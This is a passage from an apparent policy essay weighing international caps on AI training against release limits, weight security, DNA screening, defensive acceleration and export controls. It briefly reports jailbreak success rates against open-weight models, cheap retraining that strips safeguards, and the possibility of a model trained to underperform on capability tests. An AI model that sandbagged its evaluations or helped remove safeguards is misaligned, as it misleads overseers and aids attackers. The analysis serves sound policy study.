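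The next open-weight models may be considerably more dangerous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. They did so without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. In April, it was still news that a model could get through AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

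The Zero Energy network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get this performance. But performance without safeguards matters for the misuse argument, because people who download an open-weight model can often remove its safeguards. If open-weight models continue to lag by six to seven months in hacking, attackers will have one of similar ability around the middle of 2027.

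A worldwide cap could help keep dangerous capabilities from attackers if states agreed to one in time. The two OpenAI models would still exist, but the cap might stop other developers from training an equivalent and publishing the weights. Whether this is a good reason for a cap depends on what other measures would work.

### Measures short of a cap

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages: an attacker obtains a capability, uses it to cause harm and then faces the consequences. Governments can intervene at any stage, but Anderljung and Hazell prefer the later ones where possible, because restricting capabilities also prevents beneficial uses. They consider such restrictions most justified when the potential harm is especially large, other measures work poorly and the restriction can be precisely targeted.

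An engineered pandemic clearly meets the condition about harm. But a compute cap is poorly targeted, because it blocks better tutoring systems along with better weapons advisers. It can also miss specialised models, which often need little compute. Researchers used a drug-discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some probably deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

Model safeguards target misuse much more directly than development limits do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that check what users ask for, and ban customers who keep trying. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never got past those on Claude models. These researchers work at Anthropic, which sells Claude, so outside evidence is useful, and some exists for GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight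 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on a set of offensive hacking and biology tasks and it refused none of them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

Safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model's weights. Teaching open-weight models to refuse more often would not prevent misuse. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent. Developers also cannot monitor or ban users who run the model on their own machines.

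Theft of a closed model's weights is about as serious as publication, because the thief can retrain the model just as anyone can retrain a published one, and the developer may not know about the theft. A treaty could set security standards for any company whose model passes a test for dangerous abilities. Only a few companies would have to meet them at first, but the number would grow as the same abilities became cheaper to reproduce.

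A limit on open release would close attackers' easiest route to dangerous capabilities. States could ban or delay the release of weights for models that test above a certain level of ability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would voluntarily withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks is too short to fix many security flaws. Toner considers the current practice of keeping new capabilities private for months or years a limited but worthwhile form of nonproliferation.

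Restricting open release would sacrifice real benefits. AISI's researchers point out that people can run open-weight models without sending their data to anyone, adapt them to particular tasks and use them for safety research that requires access to the weights. The models are also cheap, for attackers as well as legitimate users. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated an average cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

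A release rule would need international agreement, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and a purely American or British rule would not cover them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks it is too late to keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users, and attributes the same view to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. This is true of the abilities already in circulation, but that doesn't give states a reason to give up on containing the abilities that AISI reported in December, which no open-weight model is known to have yet.

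Governments can also guard against biological attacks without regulating AI. A screening rule requires companies that make DNA to order to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Toner suggests expanding such screening, and Nielsen also mentions controls on synthesis equipment. They work whichever model the attacker consulted, including an old open-weight one. Because an attacker can order from the country with the laxest rules, these measures would be a good subject for a treaty, which would not have to mention compute.

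Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combine several restrictions on access in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their aim is nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading beyond those who already have it. Toner describes three pillars of the plan:

- Compute security: governments track advanced chips to restrict their spread.
- Information security: developers lock down the weights of models that people could misuse.
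- AI safeguards: developers use technical measures to make models less likely to help with an attack.

None of these pillars caps training. The plan assumes that some developers will have dangerous models and tries to keep everyone else from getting them. Toner is open to all three as ways to gain time, but expects them to fail as a permanent solution. Governments may be able to track hundreds of thousands of chips to a large data centre, but they are unlikely to find eight chips in a basement.

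### What a cap would add

A cap has one clear advantage over all these measures, because nobody can steal, publish or misuse a model that was never trained. Anderljung and Hazell accept that developers may sometimes have to not build a system at all if unexpected dangerous abilities become a severe enough problem.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that states let their leading companies train the model that first needs 10²⁶ FLOP but forbid them to publish the weights. If the companies guard the weights well, an outsider who can manage only 10²⁴ FLOP must still wait 4.2 years at the threefold rate, just as under the cap. The cap adds protection only where the release rule fails. A spy might steal the weights, an employee might sell them, a user might get past the safeguards, or a competitor might train a cheaper model on the closed model's answers. These risks could be serious enough to make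 the cap worth considering, but the cap would also prevent every beneficial use of the more capable model for as long as it lasted.

A uniform cap would also make dangerous capabilities harder to forecast. When leading companies train a model before others can, governments can test it and learn what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner regards better forecasting of this kind as a way to lengthen the useful part of the adaptation buffer. Under the cap, the pathogen model would become feasible at about the same time for everyone who could afford 10²⁴ FLOP. The world would have had about four extra years to prepare, but nobody would have been able to examine the danger during that time.

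Drafters could reduce this problem by letting a few supervised laboratories train models above the cap and report what they found. An alignment pessimist would object to this exemption for the same reason they would object to the research agency in Miotti's treaty, but someone worried only about misuse could accept it if the laboratories kept their model weights secure. The two concerns therefore justify different clauses here, even if both support the same cap.

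On present evidence, the risk of misuse is a better argument for release limits, weight security and DNA screening than for a cap on everyone's training. That could change if thieves repeatedly stole companies' model weights, or if developers found no way to stop competitors from using a closed model's answers to train a copy. Restricting access would then no longer be a realistic alternative to restricting development.

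### When misuse calls for more intrusion than pessimism

All of these measures gain time, which helps only if society can use it. Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises the possibility that for some technologies society can't. As Nielsen explains the hypothesis, there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and easy to use, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Nobody currently knows of one, but one candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists believe ordinary immune defences would fail to recognise them, and several who had been working towards creating them have publicly stopped.

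Nielsen argues that aligning AI would not remove this danger, because deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. An AI system good enough at science to cure diseases would also come across closely related knowledge that is dangerous. A developer can train it to keep that knowledge from users, but people disagree about what it should withhold. Armies and many open-source developers are unlikely to accept a model with censored science, and they can use much the same techniques to build one without the restrictions.

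Nielsen thinks alignment research may even make the danger arrive sooner. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped start the current AI race. Better control makes AI more attractive to customers, which speeds up the arrival of systems that could discover a recipe for ruin. This claim about incentives is hard to test, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without that research, but the argument about dual-use knowledge doesn't depend on it.

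Nielsen thinks the best reply is that people will deal with these dangers as they have dealt with earlier ones, through screening, policing and new institutions, and with AI to help them. Nielsen expects this to work well in the short term, but worries that over a longer period abilities will jump faster than institutions can respond. In a postscript, Nielsen gives a sceptic's answer to the whole argument. People in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if they had learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but law and government improved. Nielsen replies that it would be foolish to assume they will improve fast enough this time.

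Toner's disagreement with Nielsen is partly about speed. Toner expects adaptation to be the better strategy against misuse, but is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all arrive within a few years. If defences take five years to build and the buffer lasts six months, adaptation fails even without a recipe for ruin. (Defensive technology might shorten the five years, and a release rule might lengthen the six months.)

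If such a recipe did exist and no defence worked against it, the treaty would have to be extremely intrusive. Because one success anywhere would be enough, inspectors would have to find every unregistered laboratory, every copy of any model that could explain the recipe, and every computer that could run or train one. As costs fell, those computers would come to include ordinary people's machines. Even MIRI's draft would let people keep using their own computers and existing models. Toner warns that a serious attempt at permanent nonproliferation would damage freedom and still be ineffective. She also notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology.

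Limits meant to prevent misuse would also have no obvious end. Solving alignment would satisfy someone who fears misaligned AI, but it would do little to prevent misuse, since a cultist with a private copy of the model would then have a more dependable assistant. The limits could end only when people had a defence against the particular dangerous recipe, and there might be other recipes. Nielsen does not propose a surveillance regime and would rather strengthen governance and defences outside the AI companies, but admits he has no complete plan.

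The need for surveillance depends heavily on what the weapon is made of. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to build a bomb, and at least two people later developed plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the fissile material is so hard to get. When a weapon needs a rare ingredient, governments can guard the ingredient without monitoring most computers. The argument for monitoring everyone's computers is strongest for a weapon that anyone could make from common materials, and nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

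## Defensive acceleration and resilience as replies to the misuse case

Restricting access to a dangerous model delays attackers, but eventually many of them will have similar models. An alternative is to prepare by making attacks harder to carry out and less damaging. Many people who favour this approach think it makes a worldwide limit on AI development unnecessary, at least as protection against misuse.

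The argument for defensive acceleration is easiest to follow for software. An AI system that can find flaws in a program for a thief can also find them for the company that wrote it, and the company can repair them. A repaired flaw is useless to every attacker, whether they have a stolen model, an old open-weight one or no AI. A hospital that secures its own network also takes nothing away from anyone else, whereas a compute cap would deny the hospital a better diagnostic model because a stranger might misuse a similar one.

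Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy their effects. Suppose someone wants to use AI to shut down a water company. The prospect of prison might deter them, repaired software might keep them out, and engineers might keep the water running by hand if they got in. Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on development to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, but they recommend adaptation as a complement to such limits, so their framework leaves open whether a cap would also be worthwhile.

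### Extraordinary interventions and the single chokepoint

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more sceptical of restrictions. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the economy gradually, because companies need time to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. That argument gives no reason to worry less about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that they instead judge the risk of misuse by whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and by how well society prepares.

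In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify "extraordinary" regulation, including limits on what companies may release. They say an intervention can be extraordinary in three ways. It can restrict people because of a harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. It can burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. It can bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these an intervention does, the better the justification it needs. They add that a precaution is harder to justify when a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk.

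A treaty with a compute cap would clearly have the first two marks. It need not have the third, because a legislature can debate and ratify it, which may make it more accountable than an executive order. DNA screening, which Kapoor and Narayanan support, also has the first two marks to some extent, because governments would impose it before an attack and it would burden suppliers and scientists with innocent orders. That burden is much smaller than a cap's, but the difference is one of degree.

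Kapoor and Narayanan's most important claim is that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one company publishes a model's weights, or one discovery makes training much cheaper, the protection fails for everyone at once. A society that had relied on it would have few other defences. Resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, spreads defence across many organisations, so one failure matters less.

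Like Toner, they think AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because it has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. This is only partly right, since the largest training runs still need advanced chips. The claim about brittleness is therefore a much stronger objection to containing an old capability permanently than to delaying a new one at the frontier.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to multiply. To keep a capability from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones, then license each new release. Anyone who supports the first step should say where they would stop. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions,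 and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example is a little too favourable to their argument, because encryption mainly protects people, and the case for leaving a program that writes working attacks unrestricted is weaker.

They do accept some delay. They rank testing models before deployment as one of the less extraordinary measures and think it could help defenders prepare. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

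A bigger problem for these replies is that resilience needs good government. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to coordinate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities have to act on the advice they receive. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for competence at this and has an underwhelming record on resilience. A chip rule requires action from far fewer organisations, which is part of its appeal. It would be unfair to compare an imperfectly enforced cap with a well-run defence programme, because nobody has yet organised such a programme.

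### Buterin's position on compute limits

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommends many of the same defences but finds AI much more alarming. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) he described AI as a new type of mind, not just another technology, and wrote that it might overtake human intelligence. He took seriously the possibility that it could kill everyone. But he also distrusted plans that give a small group extreme power in the hope that the group will use it wisely.

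His alternative was defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people rather than restricting AI. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin argued that people can govern themselves more freely where defence is easy. Mountains helped Switzerland survive with a weak central government, while the open Eurasian steppe had the opposite effect. Similarly, better computer security reduces the need to invade people's privacy to find hackers, and faster vaccines reduce the pressure to punish people for spreading a disease. Defence is therefore partly a way to avoid the surveillance that Toner feared permanent nonproliferation would bring.

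Even in this first essay, Buterin did not rule out international limits. He credited the ozone layer's recovery to agreements like the Montreal Protocol, which restricts production of ozone-depleting chemicals. He also asked people online whether they would prefer a technology too dangerous for general use to be monopolised or delayed by ten years. They overwhelmingly chose delay, whoever the monopolist would be. Informal polls are weak evidence about public opinion, and Buterin worried that people underestimate how much harm a decade of delay would do. But the answers suggest that someone who dislikes concentrated power may prefer a limit on everyone to exclusive access for a few.

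Buterin addressed limits directly in a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025). The objection he had found most compelling was that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before defences were ready, so people would also have to slow dangerous technology. He admitted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

The first remedy he proposed was legal liability. When someone causes harm with AI, courts could hold the user responsible, as well as the companies that supplied or developed the AI. He also suggested holding owners liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. This conflicts with Kapoor and Narayanan's second mark because the owner is also a victim, though a careless owner would bear some responsibility.

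If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. In the more advanced version, manufacturers would put a secure chip in all industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer computers. The hardware would run only if it received new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorise every equipped machine, so any one body could stop them all by withholding its signature, and nobody could keep an army's machines running while switching off everyone else's.

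The proposed pause of one or two years could end before better training methods made up for the cut in compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, these methods would make up for a 90 percent cut in about 2.1 years and a 99 percent cut in about 4.2. Research would probably also slow down with so little compute, which would keep the pause effective for longer.

The pause would need preparation, though. Hardware made before the scheme began would not contain the secure chip, so factories would have to start installing it long before an emergency. The states with those factories would have to require it, and governments would have to agree on the three bodies. They might well refuse, since any one of those bodies could shut down their military AI. Buterin's fallback is thus an international agreement about compute, though it would be a much lighter burden than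 MIRI's draft until somebody used it. So d/acc keeps compute limits in reserve, but they would be available only to governments that had negotiated something like a treaty in advance.

Buterin imagined people using the pause if there were signs that a nearly superintelligent system was starting to do things that risked catastrophe. With 10 to 100 times less compute available, people would have a better chance of defeating a runaway AI. This mainly addresses loss of control, so it only indirectly supports a cap against misuse. He called both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. They would give people time to build defences.

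By late 2026 Buterin seems to have become more willing to support limits. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported on 9 November that he backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. This would slow the growth of compute, a much milder step than switching most of it off.

Later that month, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objected to "Plan C", which the writer Scott Alexander wanted to keep available. Under this plan, AI companies that care about alignment would race to widen their lead, then pause just before their systems became extremely dangerous. They would work on making one of those systems safe and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin compared this to openly nationalist arguments for winning the race, because both assume that the right people will be in front. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could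 Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also warned that if several companies followed the plan, each might treat the others' progress as a threat.

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes two of Buterin's alternatives. One is to distribute defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive advantage. The other is a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the whole model. The article adds that he expressed sympathy for developers of open-weight models and thinks published weights could give more people access to defensive tools.

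These proposals are hard to combine for a model that could do serious harm. Buterin borrows an idea from Alexander's earlier writing, that good people should prefer "asymmetric" weapons, which work better for them than for bad people. Logical debate is one example, because it favours whoever is right. An open-weight model that is good at hacking is not obviously asymmetric, since the same model that helps a small charity check its website can help a thief break into it. Dividing the weights of the most dangerous models and publishing those of the others would be consistent, but it would require a rule for deciding which models are too dangerous to publish.

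### Patching software

Kapoor and Narayanan base much of their confidence about hacking on history. Defenders answered the early internet worms with safer browsers, automated testing, rewards for people who reported flaws, and faster repairs, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Automated tools have long searched for flaws on a scale that no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this partly to defenders' deeper access to the systems they were testing.

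The same history includes a period when 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers briefly had the advantage and that government help with security might have reduced the damage. They also do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth.

Defenders also have less of an access advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read the same code. Published fixes can help attackers too, as Ament and colleagues found with Firefox. Defenders' main advantage with such software is that they may be able to look for flaws first.

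In October 2026, defenders did look for flaws before attackers, though only just in time. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70 percent of websites. They reported two critical flaws, and PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. But word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

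By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. This is good evidence that defenders can cope when a flaw is famous and the whole industry drops other work to fix it, but the industry can't do that for thousands of flaws at once.

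Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, shows how far fixing software flaws can lag behind finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About seven months after the programme began, only about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger, and some reports were probably recent. But open-weight models are close enough behind Mythos Preview that attackers may soon be able to find many of the same flaws.

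Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. This is partly reassuring, because defenders can repair the most dangerous flaws first and leave many others for later.

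But a constant share of a growing total means more attacks. At 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The comparison is rough, since attackers have had less time to exploit the 2026 flaws and one serious break-in can matter more than a hundred small ones. Still, it doesn't support the claim that defenders are keeping up.

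To repair a software flaw, somebody has to find it, write a fix, test it and release it, and then every user has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws the most and can help with writing and testing fixes, but installing them often depends on people. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to take a machine out of service and check that the new software works with its other equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk, and call Glasswing and a similar OpenAI grant programme important but insufficient.

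Encryption is an extreme case of slow installation. US security agencies and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, recently issued joint statements urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The replacement methods already exist, but organisations have to find every place where they use the old ones, and new encryption cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied.

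Defence therefore works well for popular software with capable maintainers and automatic updates. It is much less reliable for neglected systems, whose owners mostly need money and staff. A compute cap would provide neither, but it could give those owners more time to prepare for attacks that only a future model could carry out.

### Screening, vaccines and clean air

Even with a perfect recipe, a biological attacker has to get materials and equipment and learn laboratory skills that are hard to pick up from text. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to intervene at those steps now by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. They also suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find out where the safeguards fail.

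Screening is the quickest of these defences. The software exists, and many large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years. Extending screening to every supplier in every country would require legal and diplomatic work, which could easily take longer than a six-month buffer. An attacker might also evade screening by splitting an order between companies, assembling the sequence from short fragments or buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

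If prevention failed, defenders would be in a much worse position than they are with software. A vaccine developer usually can't start until somebody has identified the pathogen. For Covid-19, the first vaccine backed by a large trial received emergency authorisation in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Health organisations hope to cut this to 100 days. But an outbreak that kept doubling every three days would grow from one case to more than the world's population in that time, though a real outbreak would slow as people became immune or stayed at home. AI may speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to run trials, manufacture doses and deliver them.

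Protection that works before anyone has identified the pathogen is therefore especially valuable. Buterin illustrates this with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and an update lets pocket air testers detect it. Buildings already filter their air heavily, so the virus spreads slowly from the start. About 60 percent of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies away within two months. Without these defences, the virus might have been five times worse than Covid.

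How well this would work depends on how contagious the virus is. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks only when defences prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. For *R* = 3 that is about 67 percent, which filters and masks might achieve. For measles, *R* is usually estimated at 12 to 18, so defences would have to prevent 92 to 94 percent. A virus that contagious, like the one Nielsen imagined, could spread despite the defences in Buterin's story, though they would still slow it down and save many lives.

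It would also probably take governments and landlords years to fit air-cleaning equipment in schools, offices, trains and hospitals, even with generous funding. Markets are not a reliable source of that funding, because a landlord who filters the air protects many people who will never pay rent. Buterin sees a related problem in his own programme, since he wants defensive technology to be open and free of central control, which rules out many ordinary ways of making money from it. He proposes better methods of funding public goods, including one in which AI models estimate how much each project contributed and a human jury checks a sample of the estimates.

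The resilience argument is persuasive about preventing biological attacks but weaker about surviving one that succeeds. Defenders have more chances to stop a biological attack beforehand than they do a cyberattack, but they cannot repair the damage with a software update.

### Whether defenders need a development limit

If defences take years to build and the buffer lasts only months, a supporter of d/acc has a reason to want a development limit. Suppose vulnerable hospitals need three years to replace their old systems, and attackers can download a dangerous model six months after it first appears. The hospitals are then exposed for two and a half years. A cap that postponed the model by three years would prevent this exposure if the hospitals replaced their systems on schedule. Buterin accepts this kind of reasoning when he describes his hardware pause as a way to give humanity more time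 to prepare.

A targeted delay in release could close much of the same gap. If defenders use the model first, as they did with Mythos Preview, they gain a more capable tool as well as extra time. Under a cap, they would have to work with existing models, and some of the flaws a future attacker could find would stay hidden from them too.

But the delay has to cover every leading developer, since Glasswing's buffer lasted only until a competitor published a similar model. So even this reply to the treaty advocates seems to require an international rule, though it would restrict releasing dangerous models rather than training them.

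How long such a rule would need to last depends on the defence. A few weeks may be enough to fix a flaw in a popular browser, but fixing thousands of flaws in neglected software could take a year or more. In both cases, the rule could set a longer delay for models that do especially well on hacking tests and require developers to help pay for repairs in the meantime. The Glasswing figures suggest that much of the extra time would be wasted without that help.

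Biology is the harder case for people who think a release rule would be enough. Cleaning the air in most public buildings could take a decade, and companies probably could not protect a model's weights from spies and dishonest employees for that long. But a government could forbid developers to train models on the most dangerous biological data before it considered limiting the size of every model. A general cap on size would become a serious option if models learned the same skills without that data.

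## Dominance: equal caps, export controls and shared access

Patched software and cleaner air protect people from attackers with ordinary resources, but much less from a government or company that has more AI than everyone else combined, because it could take control without spreading a virus or hacking a hospital.

People who worry about dominance fear different winners. American and Chinese officials may each fear that the other country will pull ahead. A citizen of either country may be more afraid of their own government, or of a few people inside it who could use AI to seize power. A regulator may worry about a firm that grows too powerful to regulate.

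Measures that ease one of these fears can worsen another. If the United States merged its leading AI companies into one national project to stay ahead of China, the American official would feel safer, but the citizen would have more to fear. A treaty limiting each country's total compute wouldn't help the citizen much, because it wouldn't restrict who controls that compute, whether ten competing firms or one general.

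### What a ceiling does to a gap

All these fears concern relative power. The danger a state poses to its neighbours depends heavily on how powerful those neighbours are. An absolute cap therefore helps only if it narrows the gap between the parties or stops the leader from pulling far ahead.

Suppose state A holds 100 units of compute and state B holds 20. A treaty could treat them in several ways:

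| Rule | Holdings at first (A and B) | Holdings once both have built all they may |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 200 | 100 and 20 | 200 and 200 |
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 and 20 | 50 and 50 |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 and 20 | 100 and 20 |
| Both cut their holdings by half, then freeze | 50 and 10 | 50 and 10 |
| A gives B 40 units, then both freeze | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |

A proportional cut still leaves A with five times as much compute as B. The cut would help B if A needed some minimum amount of compute to do what B fears. For example, if designing a missile shield that made B's weapons useless took 80 units, halving everyone's compute would put the shield out of A's reach.

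An equal ceiling on compute can limit one side's lead even when it is well above what anyone holds. Suppose A starts with 100 units and B with 20, and that without a treaty A's compute would triple every year and B's would double. After three years A would have 2,700 units and B 160, a ratio of almost 17 to one. Under a ceiling of 200, A would have to stop after about eight months, when its advantage was about 6.5 to one, and B would catch up 3.3 years after the start.

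But B has to be able to get the chips. If A refused to sell them and B couldn't make its own, an equal limit for both states would leave them at 200 and 20, doubling A's advantage to ten to one.

Most proposed caps limit the size of a single training run, not the total computing power a country holds. If A and B both train the largest model the treaty allows, A can still run five times as many copies of its model, and that model may be better because A's researchers have better methods. Limiting only training runs therefore leaves much of the gap in place.

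A low training cap might do more to limit a dominant firm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projected that the largest training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. That would take hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could afford. If training runs were legally capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, many more firms could afford the largest permitted run.

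The richest firm could still serve more customers and more easily afford the paperwork that licensing requires. A government can use competition law against such a firm at home, but a small country that depends on a foreign firm has no such power over it, so it has a better reason to want international rules.

### Balance of power guarantees

Some proposals would use special hardware to limit the gap between states directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The second processor could confirm that a model took less than a given amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and perhaps disable the chip.

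In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how states could use such chips to reassure each other. They list seven "balance of power guarantees", which are measures that keep any state from getting too far ahead in AI.

Three of the seven are caps. States could cap the inputs to each model, such as its size or training compute, which would be relatively easy to verify. But algorithms would keep improving, and a state with more total compute could run more AI research assistants to improve them faster. Its lead could then keep growing even if every model stayed within the cap.

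A cap on all the compute in a country's data centres would weaken that feedback loop. Inspectors could enforce it by tracking chips through the supply chain, without the special hardware. States could instead cap what models can do, as measured by tests. This addresses the fear more directly, but a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out. A state with more chips could still run more copies of a permitted model.

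States could also agree to share their leading models or put all frontier development into one international project. They could limit their armed forces to roughly their current size, for instance by promising not to build huge fleets of drones. Such limits might fail if AI improved an army's strategy or hacking without any new equipment. Or each bloc could hold a veto, such as the ability to disable much of the other's AI compute. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this veto regularly. It would give the weaker side bargaining power when asking the leader to slow down or share.

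The cap on total compute looks like the most useful cap for preventing dominance. It limits both how many copies of a model a state can run and how large a model it can train, and it relies least on unproven technology. Aarne and Petrie call all these guarantees radical and speculative, and no chip can yet withstand tampering by a determined government.

Getting states to agree is harder. The leading state gives up the most, so it would much prefer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, a promise that its AI won't threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. It would otherwise keep its lead. A state that is behind has good reason to refuse, because the promise can only cover dangerous technologies that people can foresee. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the weaker state might have little leverage left. It should therefore press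 early for a balance of power guarantee, though that is also when the leader has most to gain by delaying.

### Export controls

A leading state that controls the chip supply can avoid this negotiation by refusing to sell. The US has gone back and forth on how much to restrict sales. In December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) adds that Chinese authorities would reportedly limit sales of some of the approved chips.

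In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules again. It said the new rule should stop people from getting round the restrictions by renting American chips in third countries (BIS (2026)). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

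The rule, in force since 19 November, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. It formally removed a control on exporting model weights, part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. American policy therefore concentrates on who can get chips.

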